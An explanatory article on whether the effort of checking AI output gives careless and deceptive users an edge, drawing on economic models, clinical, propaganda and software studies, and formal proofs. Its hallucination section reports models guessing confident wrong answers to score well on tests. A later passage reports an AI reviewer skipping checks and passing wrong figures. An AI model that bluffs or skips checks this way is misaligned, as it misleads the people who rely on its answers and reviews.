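# Does the cost of checking AI output favor careless and deceptive users?

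## What is the verification-cost argument?

The verification-cost argument holds that generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, images and code on request, does more for spammers, sellers of fake research and propagandists than for careful professionals. These programs make it very easy to produce something that looks right, but finding out whether it is right still takes time and often expertise. Someone who needs a correct result has to do that checking, which anyone who only needs a plausible result can skip.

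Suppose a doctor and the owner of a content farm, a website that publishes large volumes of cheap material to earn advertising money, ask the same model for the same article on how to take a common blood thinner. Both have a readable draft within a minute. The doctor wants to give the article to patients, so she must check the doses, drug interactions and advice on missed tablets against a reliable source. The owner earns money when visitors see the advertisements, and a wrong dose won't lose him money unless somebody complains, so he can publish the draft as it is.

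The generation cost of an item, such as an article, paper, report or post, is the time and money needed to produce it. Its verification cost is the time and money needed to check whether it is correct or fit for its purpose. The doctor and the content-farm owner face the same generation cost, but only the doctor bears the verification cost. If ten drafts in a hundred contain a dangerous error, the doctor can use the other ninety once she has identified them, while the owner can use all hundred. The usable share, written *p*, is the fraction of outputs good enough for the user's purpose, so it depends on that purpose as much as on the model.

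### Why fluent output still needs checking

A quick read does not expose a model's mistakes, because its false statements are as fluent as its true ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces these plausible falsehoods, commonly called hallucinations, to two stages of training. During pretraining, a model learns the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. Models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

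Developers then refine the model, often to reduce such errors, and measure it on tests. Most of these tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so a model tuned to score well will guess. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

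None of this establishes how often a current model errs on a given task. The literature review in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. It also cites a finding by Kadavath and colleagues that larger models are reasonably good at estimating whether their own answers are right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. If a model reliably marked its doubtful statements, the doctor would have less to do, since she could concentrate on those. The verification-cost argument doesn't need a result as strong as Xu's theorem. It requires only that some errors remain and that the user can't spot them just by reading the text.

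### Careful, careless and deceptive users

A careful user checks AI output before using it and fixes or discards what fails. A careless user passes it on unchecked, without intending to deceive anyone. A deceptive user benefits when others believe the output, whether or not it is true.

Respectable organizations can be careless. In The Markup's *Decoding the Hype About AI* (2023), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described how the technology site CNET had published as many as 75 AI-written articles without proper disclosure. CNET claimed that its editors had rigorously fact-checked them, but some contained errors that a human writer would most likely have avoided. Narayanan thought people had turned to the tool because of practical constraints, not out of malice.

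The content-farm owner is hard to classify as either careless or deceptive. The Irish Times column *Why chatbots are bound to spout bulls**t* (2023) illustrates this with the Macedonian teenagers who became notorious for "fake news". They made up sensational stories to get attention, clicks and advertising revenue, and deceiving people was not the goal. Still, a made-up story draws more attention if readers take it for news, and a page of health advice is worth little to its owner if visitors know that nobody has checked it.

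### Where the argument comes from

An early version of the argument appears in CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a May 2021 report from a Georgetown University center that studies security and technology. Its researchers tested GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns, such as writing many short messages on one theme or rewriting a news story with a slant. GPT-3 tended to lose focus and drift toward extreme views, but the researchers judged these faults less significant in disinformation work. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes their remark that such systems seem "more adept as fabulists than as staid truth-tellers".

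Deceivers may check AI output too. In the same report, GPT-3 did best when a skilled human wrote the prompts and chose among the results. A propagandist who works this way checks whether a message will persuade, which is usually quicker to judge than whether it is true.

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, his student at Princeton, gave the argument its best-known form in December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT came out. They wrote that developers train language models to produce plausible text, and that users cannot tell when an answer is wrong unless they already know the right one. But they saw three kinds of task for which the models were useful. The first is work that the user can easily check, such as debugging, because a programmer can usually confirm a bug once the model has pointed to it. (They were less sure about writing new code, where checking might take longer than writing by hand.)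 The second is work where truth is irrelevant, such as fiction. The third is work for which part of the training data serves as a source of truth, such as translation, since many web pages exist in more than one language.

In all these tasks, the user avoids a large verification cost. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) see the same pattern in the market. The first AI systems to spread widely handled chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can verify in seconds. Narayanan and Kapoor did not list content farms, but these fit under fiction because their owners, like novelists, do not need the text to be true. Unlike a novelist's readers, however, a content farm's readers do not know this.

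Their example was Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions and earn points that bring privileges. After ChatGPT's release, users posted thousands of incorrect answers written with it. The answers had the right style, so experts had to examine them before anyone could remove them. Within a week the site banned answers generated with ChatGPT, including ones that would otherwise have been acceptable. In its announcement, quoted in Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT for Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*, the site blamed the ease of producing answers that looked good and the many people posting them "without the expertise or willingness to verify" that they were correct. Most of these people were apparently experimenting with a new tool, which was careless rather than deceptive.

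Narayanan and Kapoor called ChatGPT a "bullshit generator", using the term in Harry Frankfurt's sense. In *On Bullshit*, Frankfurt distinguishes liars, who must track the truth to lead people away from it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether a statement is true as long as it serves their purpose. Bullshit can therefore be true. Philosophers disagree about whether a program without intentions can bullshit in this sense, but the verification-cost argument does not depend on the answer, because Frankfurt's description fits some users. For example, a content-farm owner who publishes an article on blood thinners without trying to find out whether it is accurate is bullshitting, even if every claim in it is true.

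Early commentators disagreed about how much misinformation would follow. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that spammers were already using GPT-3 for search engine marketing and would be delighted with ChatGPT, but they disagreed with claims that misinformation would soon overwhelm the web. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus forecast a "tidal wave" of it in Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*. He argued that a model's unreliability doesn't hinder, and even helps, some propagandists, because they aim to flood the public with contradictory stories until nobody knows what to trust.

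Neither forecast had much support. Narayanan and Kapoor expressed their doubt in a single sentence, and in the same essay they thought it far from obvious that people would soon use chatbots in everyday life, which people now do. Marcus compared the cost of a custom-trained model, under $500,000, with the more than $1 million a month that Russian troll farms spent around the 2016 election. His comparison covers the cost of producing text, but not how many people would read it or believe it.

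### Pushing the cost onto recipients

Some recent versions of the argument put more weight on the recipient, meaning whoever must judge an item that someone else made (a reader, editor, reviewer, maintainer, court or platform). In *Adversarial Communication*, the programmer Glyph (2026) argues that because nobody can predict where a model will go wrong, a user who cares about the consequences must check every result rather than a sample. Glyph adds that this often takes as much effort as doing the work by hand, so anyone who wants to save effort has to make somebody else do the checking.

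Glyph's main example is a programmer who has a model write a very large change to a company's software and sends it to a colleague for review. The colleague cannot take it all in, has other work waiting and eventually approves it. If the change succeeds, the programmer gets a promotion. If it causes a failure, people blame the reviewer. Spam works the same way, because the recipient does the sorting and the sender can accept a very low success rate.

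The argument's weak point is its premise that checking takes about as much effort as the work itself. Glyph offers no measurements, and debugging shows that the premise cannot hold for every task. It is also not always wrong to burden a recipient. Glyph allows that a patient might be justified in using a model to file appeals against an insurer that routinely denies claims.

Besides content farms, three other kinds of operation matter to the argument, because their operators can profit from an item without its being true or useful:

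- **Search spam** consists of pages made to rank in search engines, or to be cited by chatbots, rather than to serve readers. Google bans mass-produced pages of this kind "no matter how it's created", and its spam policies now also cover attempts to manipulate AI-written answers in its search results.
- A **paper mill** is a business that sells fabricated or low-quality scientific papers, or places on their author lists. According to *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills*, some mills also sell citations and peer review.
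- An **influence operation** is a covert, coordinated effort to sway opinion, often run or paid for by a state. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) makes concealment part of the definition: the people behind the operation hide who they are or what they intend.

NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, uses a narrower test for content farms that rely on AI. A site meets the test if a substantial portion of its content comes from AI, the site does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that humans wrote the content.

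### Three claims in one

Glyph's post, like much writing on the subject, runs together three claims that can be true or false independently:

- **(a)** People who skip checks save a larger share of their costs than people who check.
- **(b)** People who skip checks gain more in total than careful users do.
- **(c)** People who skip checks impose costs on others that careful users do not.

Claim (a) is close to arithmetic. If AI reduces the work of producing text but not the work of checking it, people who never checked save the largest share of their effort. The claim can still fail where writing was never the main expense, because free text then saves little. A propagandist also needs accounts, websites and ways to avoid being caught, which is why the CSET researchers advised defenders to go after fake accounts instead of trying to work out who or what wrote a text.

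Claim (b) does not follow from (a), as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the doctor's article used to take $200 worth of her time, half for writing and half for checking. With AI she saves $100, or 50%. The content-farm owner used to pay a freelancer $20 per article and now pays almost nothing, so he saves nearly 100%, but only about $20. He gains more in total only if he publishes more than five articles for each of hers and still finds readers for them, while his competitors do the same with the same tool. Comparing the two groups also requires knowing how many people are in each and what their work is worth. Evidence for (b) has to come from earnings, audiences and measured productivity. A count of AI-written websites shows that publishing has become cheap and that some people expect to profit from it, but not that they do.

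Claim (c) is about other people's losses, which need not match anyone's gain. The Stack Overflow posters stood to win a few points on a website, yet experts had to spend hours examining their answers. A novelist who never checks the model's facts may save a lot of time and burden nobody. In science the burden can multiply because, as *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out, every later reader or reviewer who wants to rely on a paper has to verify it again.

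Catalini and colleagues connect (a) with (c) in an economic model. As the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of verifying it, using unverified output becomes rational for an individual firm, because the firm keeps the savings while others carry part of the risk. The model explains why a firm might do this, but it can't establish how many firms do or how much they earn from it. Similarly, evidence that reviewers are overloaded supports (c) but doesn't show whether the people who overloaded them made money.

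## When does checking use up the time that AI saves?

A careful user pays for every draft, including those that fail the check. Call the generation cost of one draft *g* and its verification cost *v*. If half the drafts are usable, she needs two on average to get a usable one, and if a quarter are usable, she needs four. In general she needs 1/*p* drafts, where *p* is the usable share, which gives:

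cost of one accepted item = (*g* + *v*) / *p*

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses the same reasoning to price a language model's correct answers, dividing the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. That measure includes only the cost of running the model. Adding *v* accounts for the work a person does to find out which attempts succeeded.

AI helps a careful user only if this time is less than *h*, the time it takes to make the item by hand. Because *g* is usually tiny, this roughly means that the time to check a draft, divided by *h*, must be less than the fraction of drafts that pass. If half of them pass, checking one must take less than half as long as writing one by hand. A user who skips the check spends only *g*.

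The formula assumes that the user checks every draft in full, never misjudges one and throws away those that fail. If she instead replaces each failed draft with her own work, her average time is *g* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*h*. The total is different, but AI still saves time only when *g* + *v* is less than *ph*.

### A careful writer and a careless one

Suppose a careful writer needs 60 minutes to write an article by hand, and a model can draft one in a minute. If checking a draft takes her 40 minutes and half the drafts pass, each accepted article takes an average of (1 + 40)/0.5 = 82 minutes, so writing by hand is faster. If checking takes 10 minutes and nine drafts in ten pass, each accepted article takes (1 + 10)/0.9, or about 12 minutes.

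A careless writer who used to spend 20 minutes on an article now publishes the model's draft after one minute. Before AI, he could produce three articles for each one a careful writer produced. Now he can produce about twelve for each of hers, even in the case that suits her best. In that case, AI saves her 80% of her time and him 95%, so her output rises fivefold and his twentyfold. When checking takes 40 minutes, she keeps writing by hand, and he can produce sixty articles for each of hers.

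### Professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much time AI saves after review, using an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. On average, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to review a finished one. GPT-5 produced drafts 90 times faster than the experts, and graders preferred its draft to the expert's work 39% of the time. If an expert reviews each draft and requests another until one is better than the expert's own work, the speedup falls from 90 times to 1.39 times.

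Reviewing an output here takes 27% as long as doing the task by hand, so slightly more than 27% of a model's outputs must be usable for it to be worth using. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have more than doubled the time per task, while the small model o4-mini, at 29.1%, would have saved a little. These are calculations from average times, and nobody observed experts working this way.

Even if a better model raised the usable share to 100%, the expert would still have to review its output. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that this limits the speedup to about 3.7 times (404/109), however fast or accurate the model is, unless review gets faster.

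At a Dutch academic hospital, checking AI drafts used up the time they saved in writing. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues followed 100 clinicians who sent 919 replies over 16 weeks in 2024 (*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 2025). The records software offered a GPT-4 draft for each message, and the clinicians started from it 58% of the time. When they kept a substantial part of the draft, they spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 for replies they began from scratch. But they spent 53 seconds reading before they started, compared with 34. The median total was 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

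The clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the two groups of messages may have differed, and the replies based on drafts were longer. Still, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports similar results from other hospitals, where clinicians in live pilots edited nearly every draft and the time savings were inconsistent.

Drafts from later systems may need less editing. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, had six clinicians rate drafts without knowing where they came from. The clinicians thought that drafts from a hospital's own systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, would take much less editing than those from the commercial records software, but nobody timed the editing.

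### What a propagandist pays

Propagandists who care about quality face the same arithmetic. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, considers an operation that pays people to write short social media posts. It could have them review a model's posts instead, and this is cheaper whenever:

(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) / *p* < *w*/*L*

| Symbol | Meaning | Musser's 2023 estimate |
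|---|---|---|
| *w* | a worker's hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| *L* | posts that a worker writes by hand in an hour | 5 to 25 |
| *α* | how many times faster a worker can prompt the model and review its output than write a post | 2 to 10 |
| *IC* | inference cost, the cost of running the model for one output | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| *p* | share of outputs that the operation can use, if need be after a light edit | left open |

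The left side is again the cost of one accepted item, with *IC* as the generation cost and *w*/(*αL*) as the verification cost. The right side is the cost of a handwritten post.

The wages and output rates come from press reports about Russian troll farms. BuzzFeed News found job advertisements from 2014 and 2015 in which the St. Petersburg-based Internet Research Agency offered the equivalent of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour. In 2022, Cyber Front Z, which appears to have links to the agency, offered a reporter for the newspaper Fontanka a job at $1.41 to $2.78 an hour. Its staff had to write 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour. Earlier, agency staff who ran Twitter accounts had to write only five or six posts an hour. For *α*, Musser had to rely on studies of programmers completing code with AI, a very different task from writing propaganda.

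Musser drew values at random from these ranges 10,000 times. A handwritten post cost $0.44 on average. Running the model costs $0.01 per output, which is the full cost of a post that nobody reviews. Reviewing an output adds about $0.07 when *α* is at its midpoint of 6. An accepted post then costs about $0.17 if half the outputs are usable and about $0.33 if a quarter are.

Since the inference cost is so small, the inequality is roughly *α* > 1/*p*. The speedup from reviewing instead of writing must exceed the number of outputs a worker reviews to find a usable one. Across the random draws, savings began on average when 25% of outputs were usable. The 95% interval was wide, from 12% to 51%, mostly because *α* was uncertain. When 75% of outputs were usable, the operation cut its writing costs by about 67%. That saved about $3 million over a campaign of 10 million posts, with an interval of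 $430,000 to $9.4 million. A highly reliable model could save up to 70%.

These savings apply only to writing the posts, which can cost less than maintaining the fake accounts that spread them. Monitoring by model providers would reduce the savings only slightly if the operation could switch to an open-weight model, which it can download and run without monitoring.

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry, Musser and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler condition by treating the inference cost as negligible. AI is cheaper if the number of posts a person can review in an hour, divided by the number they can write, exceeds 1/*p*, where *p* is the share of outputs that are usable. If just over 20% are usable, AI is cheaper as long as someone can read five posts in the time it takes to write one. That seems easy for short posts, but Goldstein and colleagues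 did not measure either figure in a real operation.

Generation has become cheaper since then. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), generating a whole misinformation article cost between about 0.1 and 1.4 US cents. Suppose Musser's inference cost fell from a cent per post to a tenth of a cent. If half the posts were usable, the cost of a reviewed post would fall from $0.17 to $0.15, while an unreviewed post would cost a tenth as much as before. Cheaper generation therefore mainly helps operations that review nothing. Automating the review doesn't close the gap, at least at the prices in *VEX-Bench*, where an AI agent's fact-check cost 13 times as much as the article for one model and more than 100 times as much for the cheapest models.

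Musser did not expect most propagandists to stop reviewing posts, because consistent, well-written posts matter to most campaigns. Full automation could suit a campaign meant only to distract people, where the quality of any single post hardly matters.

### Why the usable share depends on the purpose

A draft that a doctor has to throw away may still work for someone who only needs readers to believe it. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3's answers to 150 questions from an online medical forum. Four physicians judged the answers, and 56% met the standard for high accuracy. Lay participants who saw a selection of the answers accepted 95% of the high-accuracy ones and 87% of the low-accuracy ones as valid, compared with 81% of answers written by doctors.

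On these figures, the usable share is 56% for a clinic that needs accurate answers and about 91% for a website owner who needs only answers that visitors accept. The owner also doesn't need to find out which answers are wrong. GPT-3 is an old model, so these percentages are out of date, but the gap between them comes from the difference between the two standards. Musser cites a similar figure for propaganda. When researchers had GPT-3 write 18 articles arguing the same points as known propaganda, only two missed the point, so the usable share was 89% by an undemanding test.

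Readers are not always so easy to convince. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) reports a survey in which 115 people judged five inaccurate pieces of chatbot health advice. Between 11% and 36% of them rated each piece accurate. The researchers had deliberately asked for inaccurate advice, so its errors may have been more obvious than those GPT-3 made by accident. A deceiver whose readers notice errors also has a lower usable share.

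The share of answers a careful user can use also depends on her standard. *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses* graded 90 answers about sedation. Only four were free of confabulation (invented or unsupported statements). Another 84 had minor faults, mostly overgeneralized or incomplete statements, and none were seriously misleading. A doctor who accepts minor faults can use 98% of these answers, while one who rejects every fault can use 4% and would go through more than 20 drafts, on average, to get a usable one.

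The same is true of the professional tasks in *GDPval*, where a draft counted as usable only if it beat an expert's own work. Other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing drafts most often called them "acceptable but subpar", and rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If every draft not rated bad or catastrophic counts as usable, the usable share rises from 39% to roughly 80%, and the speedup from 1.39 to nearly 3.

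Deceptive users' aims can also make AI less useful to them. An accurate, balanced article is useless to a propagandist who wants a slanted one, and Musser notes that safety measures make commercial models refuse some malicious requests.

### Limited demand, costly errors and lighter checks

Producing twelve articles for every one of the careful writer's helps the careless writer only if people want them. Suppose each writer can sell at most ten articles in an eight-hour day. Before AI, she wrote and sold eight, while he sold ten after 200 minutes' work. With AI, if checking an article takes her 10 minutes, both sell ten. He saves 190 minutes a day, while she saves almost six hours and sells two more articles. When demand is limited, the careful writer can gain more from AI even though the careless one can produce far more.

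Unchecked errors can also harm the sender. Lijo calculates how much harm is tolerable by dividing the time saved by the extra errors that get through. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. For the careful writer in the better case, dropping the check would save about 11 minutes an article and let through one bad article in ten. That is worthwhile if a bad article loses her less than about 110 minutes. A wrong dose would be far worse for the doctor than losing 110 minutes, but it may do a content-farm owner no harm. Unchecked output can expose propagandists too. Musser mentions networks of Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently because nobody had read the output, and a post like that reveals the automation.

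Often the person who skips the check is not the one harmed by the error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who can do a task by hand, use AI and check it, or use AI unchecked. She weighs her effort against what she personally gains from success and loses from failure, which may be less than what her employer gains or loses. In the model, a tiny difference in how well she spots errors can abruptly change which option she chooses. Some employees in the model do worse work with AI than without it, even though they judge the AI's reliability correctly and choose what is best for themselves. If the model is right, carefulness is partly a response to incentives, and the same person may check AI output in one job but not in another.

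Users can also stop checking partway. In Lijo's model, checking finds the most errors in the first few minutes. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, five minutes of checking catches 63% of errors, ten minutes 86% and twenty minutes 98%. Checking isn't worth the time if the error rate is low enough. For an error that takes ten minutes to fix if caught and ten hours if missed, the threshold is about 0.85%. But a user who wants to be 95% sure that an AI model's error rate is that low must first check 352 drafts and find no errors.

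A tool can also help its user decide what to check. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, found that reviewers had to check everything from a tool that gave no sign of its confidence. When the tool had to cite sources and state its confidence, they could check only 49% of its output, and errors stayed within the permitted level in 17 of 20 configurations. This counts against Glyph's view that a careful user must check every result. If the writer who spends 40 minutes on each check could safely skip half of her checks, her time per article would drop from 82 minutes to (1 + 20)/0.5 = 42 minutes, and AI would save her time after all.

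Lighter checking is risky when the user overrates the model. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that compared AI-written financial briefs with company filings, after planting a wrong figure in 30% of the briefs. When the reviewer was given the true rate, it caught every wrong figure. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the time values Lijo set in the instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work. A person might not follow those values as closely as the model did.

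## How much do careful users gain after checking?

Careful users gain most when a computer can do the checking. In mathematics, a program can verify every step of a proof. In software, a program can test the code, although a colleague usually also reads it. In law, medicine and office work, people have to do nearly all the checking themselves, and their gains are smaller or harder to measure.

### Mathematics

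Mathematical proofs took a lot of work to check long before AI. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A prize offered in 1908 for a proof drew 621 wrong proofs in its first year. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into an intensive review, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, and Wiles spent a year trying to repair it. This history comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and in 2026 published a version of the proof that a computer can check.

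The checking program is Lean, a proof assistant. Someone writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean's formal language, including steps a mathematician would skip as obvious. Lean's core program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof, however convincing it looks.

Writing the formal version of a proof used to be the hard part. In 2024, mathematicians began a joint project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which they expected to take years. Dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the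 Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the result is about 43.1 million lines long.

A person must still check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. A version of Fermat's theorem that mistakenly covered only the case *n* = 4 would be true and much easier to prove, and Lean would accept it. This check is short for the real theorem. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal, according to a longer account by Anthropic, and a comparison program confirmed that it matched the statement in Lean's main community library. Nobody has to read the 29,500 intermediate theorems to trust the result, because a misstated one could not make an invalid final proof pass.

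The classification of finite simple groups requires more reading. Its statement mentions 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional groups, and an error in any of their definitions would change the theorem's meaning. Someone who wants to rely on the theorem has to check those definitions but can leave the proof to Lean's kernel. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the kernel checked every logical step.

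The reader also needs to check which axioms a proof uses. The security company Trail of Bits shows in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) a few lines of nonsense that Lean marked as a correct proof. The company exploited a bug in a function that extracts part of a text. For a position far beyond the end of the text, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled version gave the whole text. Together, these results "proved" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

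The trick relied on an extra axiom that makes Lean trust its compiler, not on a fault in the kernel. This axiom shows up when a user has Lean list what a proof depends on. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

With a checker like this, the verification cost *v* in the formula for the cost of an accepted item, (*g* + *v*)/*p*, is mostly computing time, so the usable share *p* can be low without wasting people's time. Most of the cost is now generation. The proof of Fermat's theorem took about six billion tokens (word fragments) of model output, and several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project.

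The checker also benefits recipients, because a referee can run Lean too, so a careless author cannot pass off a wrong formal proof as a right one. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Anthropic that without formalization, checking AI-written mathematics is "typically an extremely costly human-led process". Checking can also improve on published human work. Axiom's project found 34 noteworthy deviations from the published proof, including a flawed argument for one major component, which Axiom's staff replaced with a different argument.

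Lean does not cover all of mathematics yet. A researcher at Math, Inc., another company that formalizes proofs with AI, told Scientific American that many areas still lack the necessary building blocks. Lean also cannot determine whether a theorem is worth proving. Easy and reliable checks are even rarer outside mathematics. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, argue that such checks exist only for formal material such as proofs, running programs and games with fixed rules. Few people prove theorems for a living, so these successes are better evidence of what easy checking makes possible than of the total benefit of AI.

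### Software: the METR trials

Far more people write software. Many projects, such as the data-transfer tool curl, run automatic tests on every change. These tests catch many errors with little effort, but they only cover what somebody thought to test, so a colleague usually reads each proposed change, called a pull request, before it is added to the main code.

Early studies of AI in software found moderate gains. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three field experiments covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with access to a tool that suggests code as they type completed about 26% more tasks, though the standard error was 10 percentage points.

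A smaller trial that year found instead that AI slowed developers down. The research organization METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20%.

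Checking explains only part of the slowdown. The developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to its code. But screen recordings showed that they spent only 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up AI output. If a task took 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, reviewing and cleaning up took about 11 of the 119 minutes, so the task would still have taken about 108 minutes without them. Writing prompts, waiting and idle time also added to the total. Becker and colleagues thought that the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, and the size of those projects, limited how much the AI could help.

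These results are now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero.

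METR considers even these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and these were probably the tasks on which AI helped most. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long any one task took.

Self-reported gains are much larger. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can overstate value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that matter little to the project. METR's staff, who knew about the gap between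 the believed and measured effects of AI in the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

Records of actual work are also inconclusive. METR used 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its staff to estimate that AI made the tasks they did with it 1.5 to 13 times faster. It treats this as a soft upper bound, partly because the time each task would have taken by hand was a model's estimate.

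### Software: review as the bottleneck

Two larger studies followed code after developers had written it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for each engineer to merge twice as many pull requests within a year, with the help of AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

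That increase may not all have come from AI. Comparing developers with their own earlier output, and with colleagues in the same month, gives a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times. Splitting the same work into smaller pieces does not seem to explain the gain, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

Quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these coarse measures miss failures that nobody traced to a particular change, and code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

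The company did not check all this extra code the way it used to. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Multiplying these shares by each developer's monthly output gives a rough picture of where the increase went:

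| Pull requests per developer per month | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 8 | 9 |
| Human approval without comment | 11 | 21 |
| No human review | 2 | 14 |
| All | 21 | 44 |

On this estimate, the number of changes that drew a human comment stayed about the same, and nearly all the growth was in changes that a colleague approved without comment or never looked at. Some of those colleagues may have read the code carefully before approving it, and whoever wrote the code may have checked it before submitting it. AI tools also reviewed about 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%. Still, the doubling is not a gain made with the same amount of checking as before. If the stable revert rate is a fair guide to quality, much of the old human review was unnecessary, but if it is not, some of the problems have yet to appear.

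AI reviewers give developers more to check. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of the developers surveyed said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same author.

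Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar bottleneck among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers with the full range of tools, including agents that work unattended, saved 180% more changes to their code, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (finished versions for others to use).

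Their explanation is that code and human effort are poor substitutes. At each stage, someone must review the code, combine it with other work or decide to publish it, and more code does not replace that effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that one could not replace the other at all. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, shows what this implies:

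output = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *X* is the amount of code and *H* is the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, both set at 1 before AI. If code rises to 2.8 times its old level and human effort stays the same, output rises by about 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26%. If human effort also doubled, or if AI made each hour of it twice as productive, output would be about 2.3 times its old level. Careful users may therefore now gain more from checking code faster than from writing it faster.

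Automated tests can also hold code back. O'Reilly reports that CircleCI, which builds and tests software for other firms, analyzed 28 million automated runs. The number of runs rose by 59%, but for the median team, activity on the main version of the code fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest share in five years. The checks take little effort to run, but a person or a model must repair what fails.

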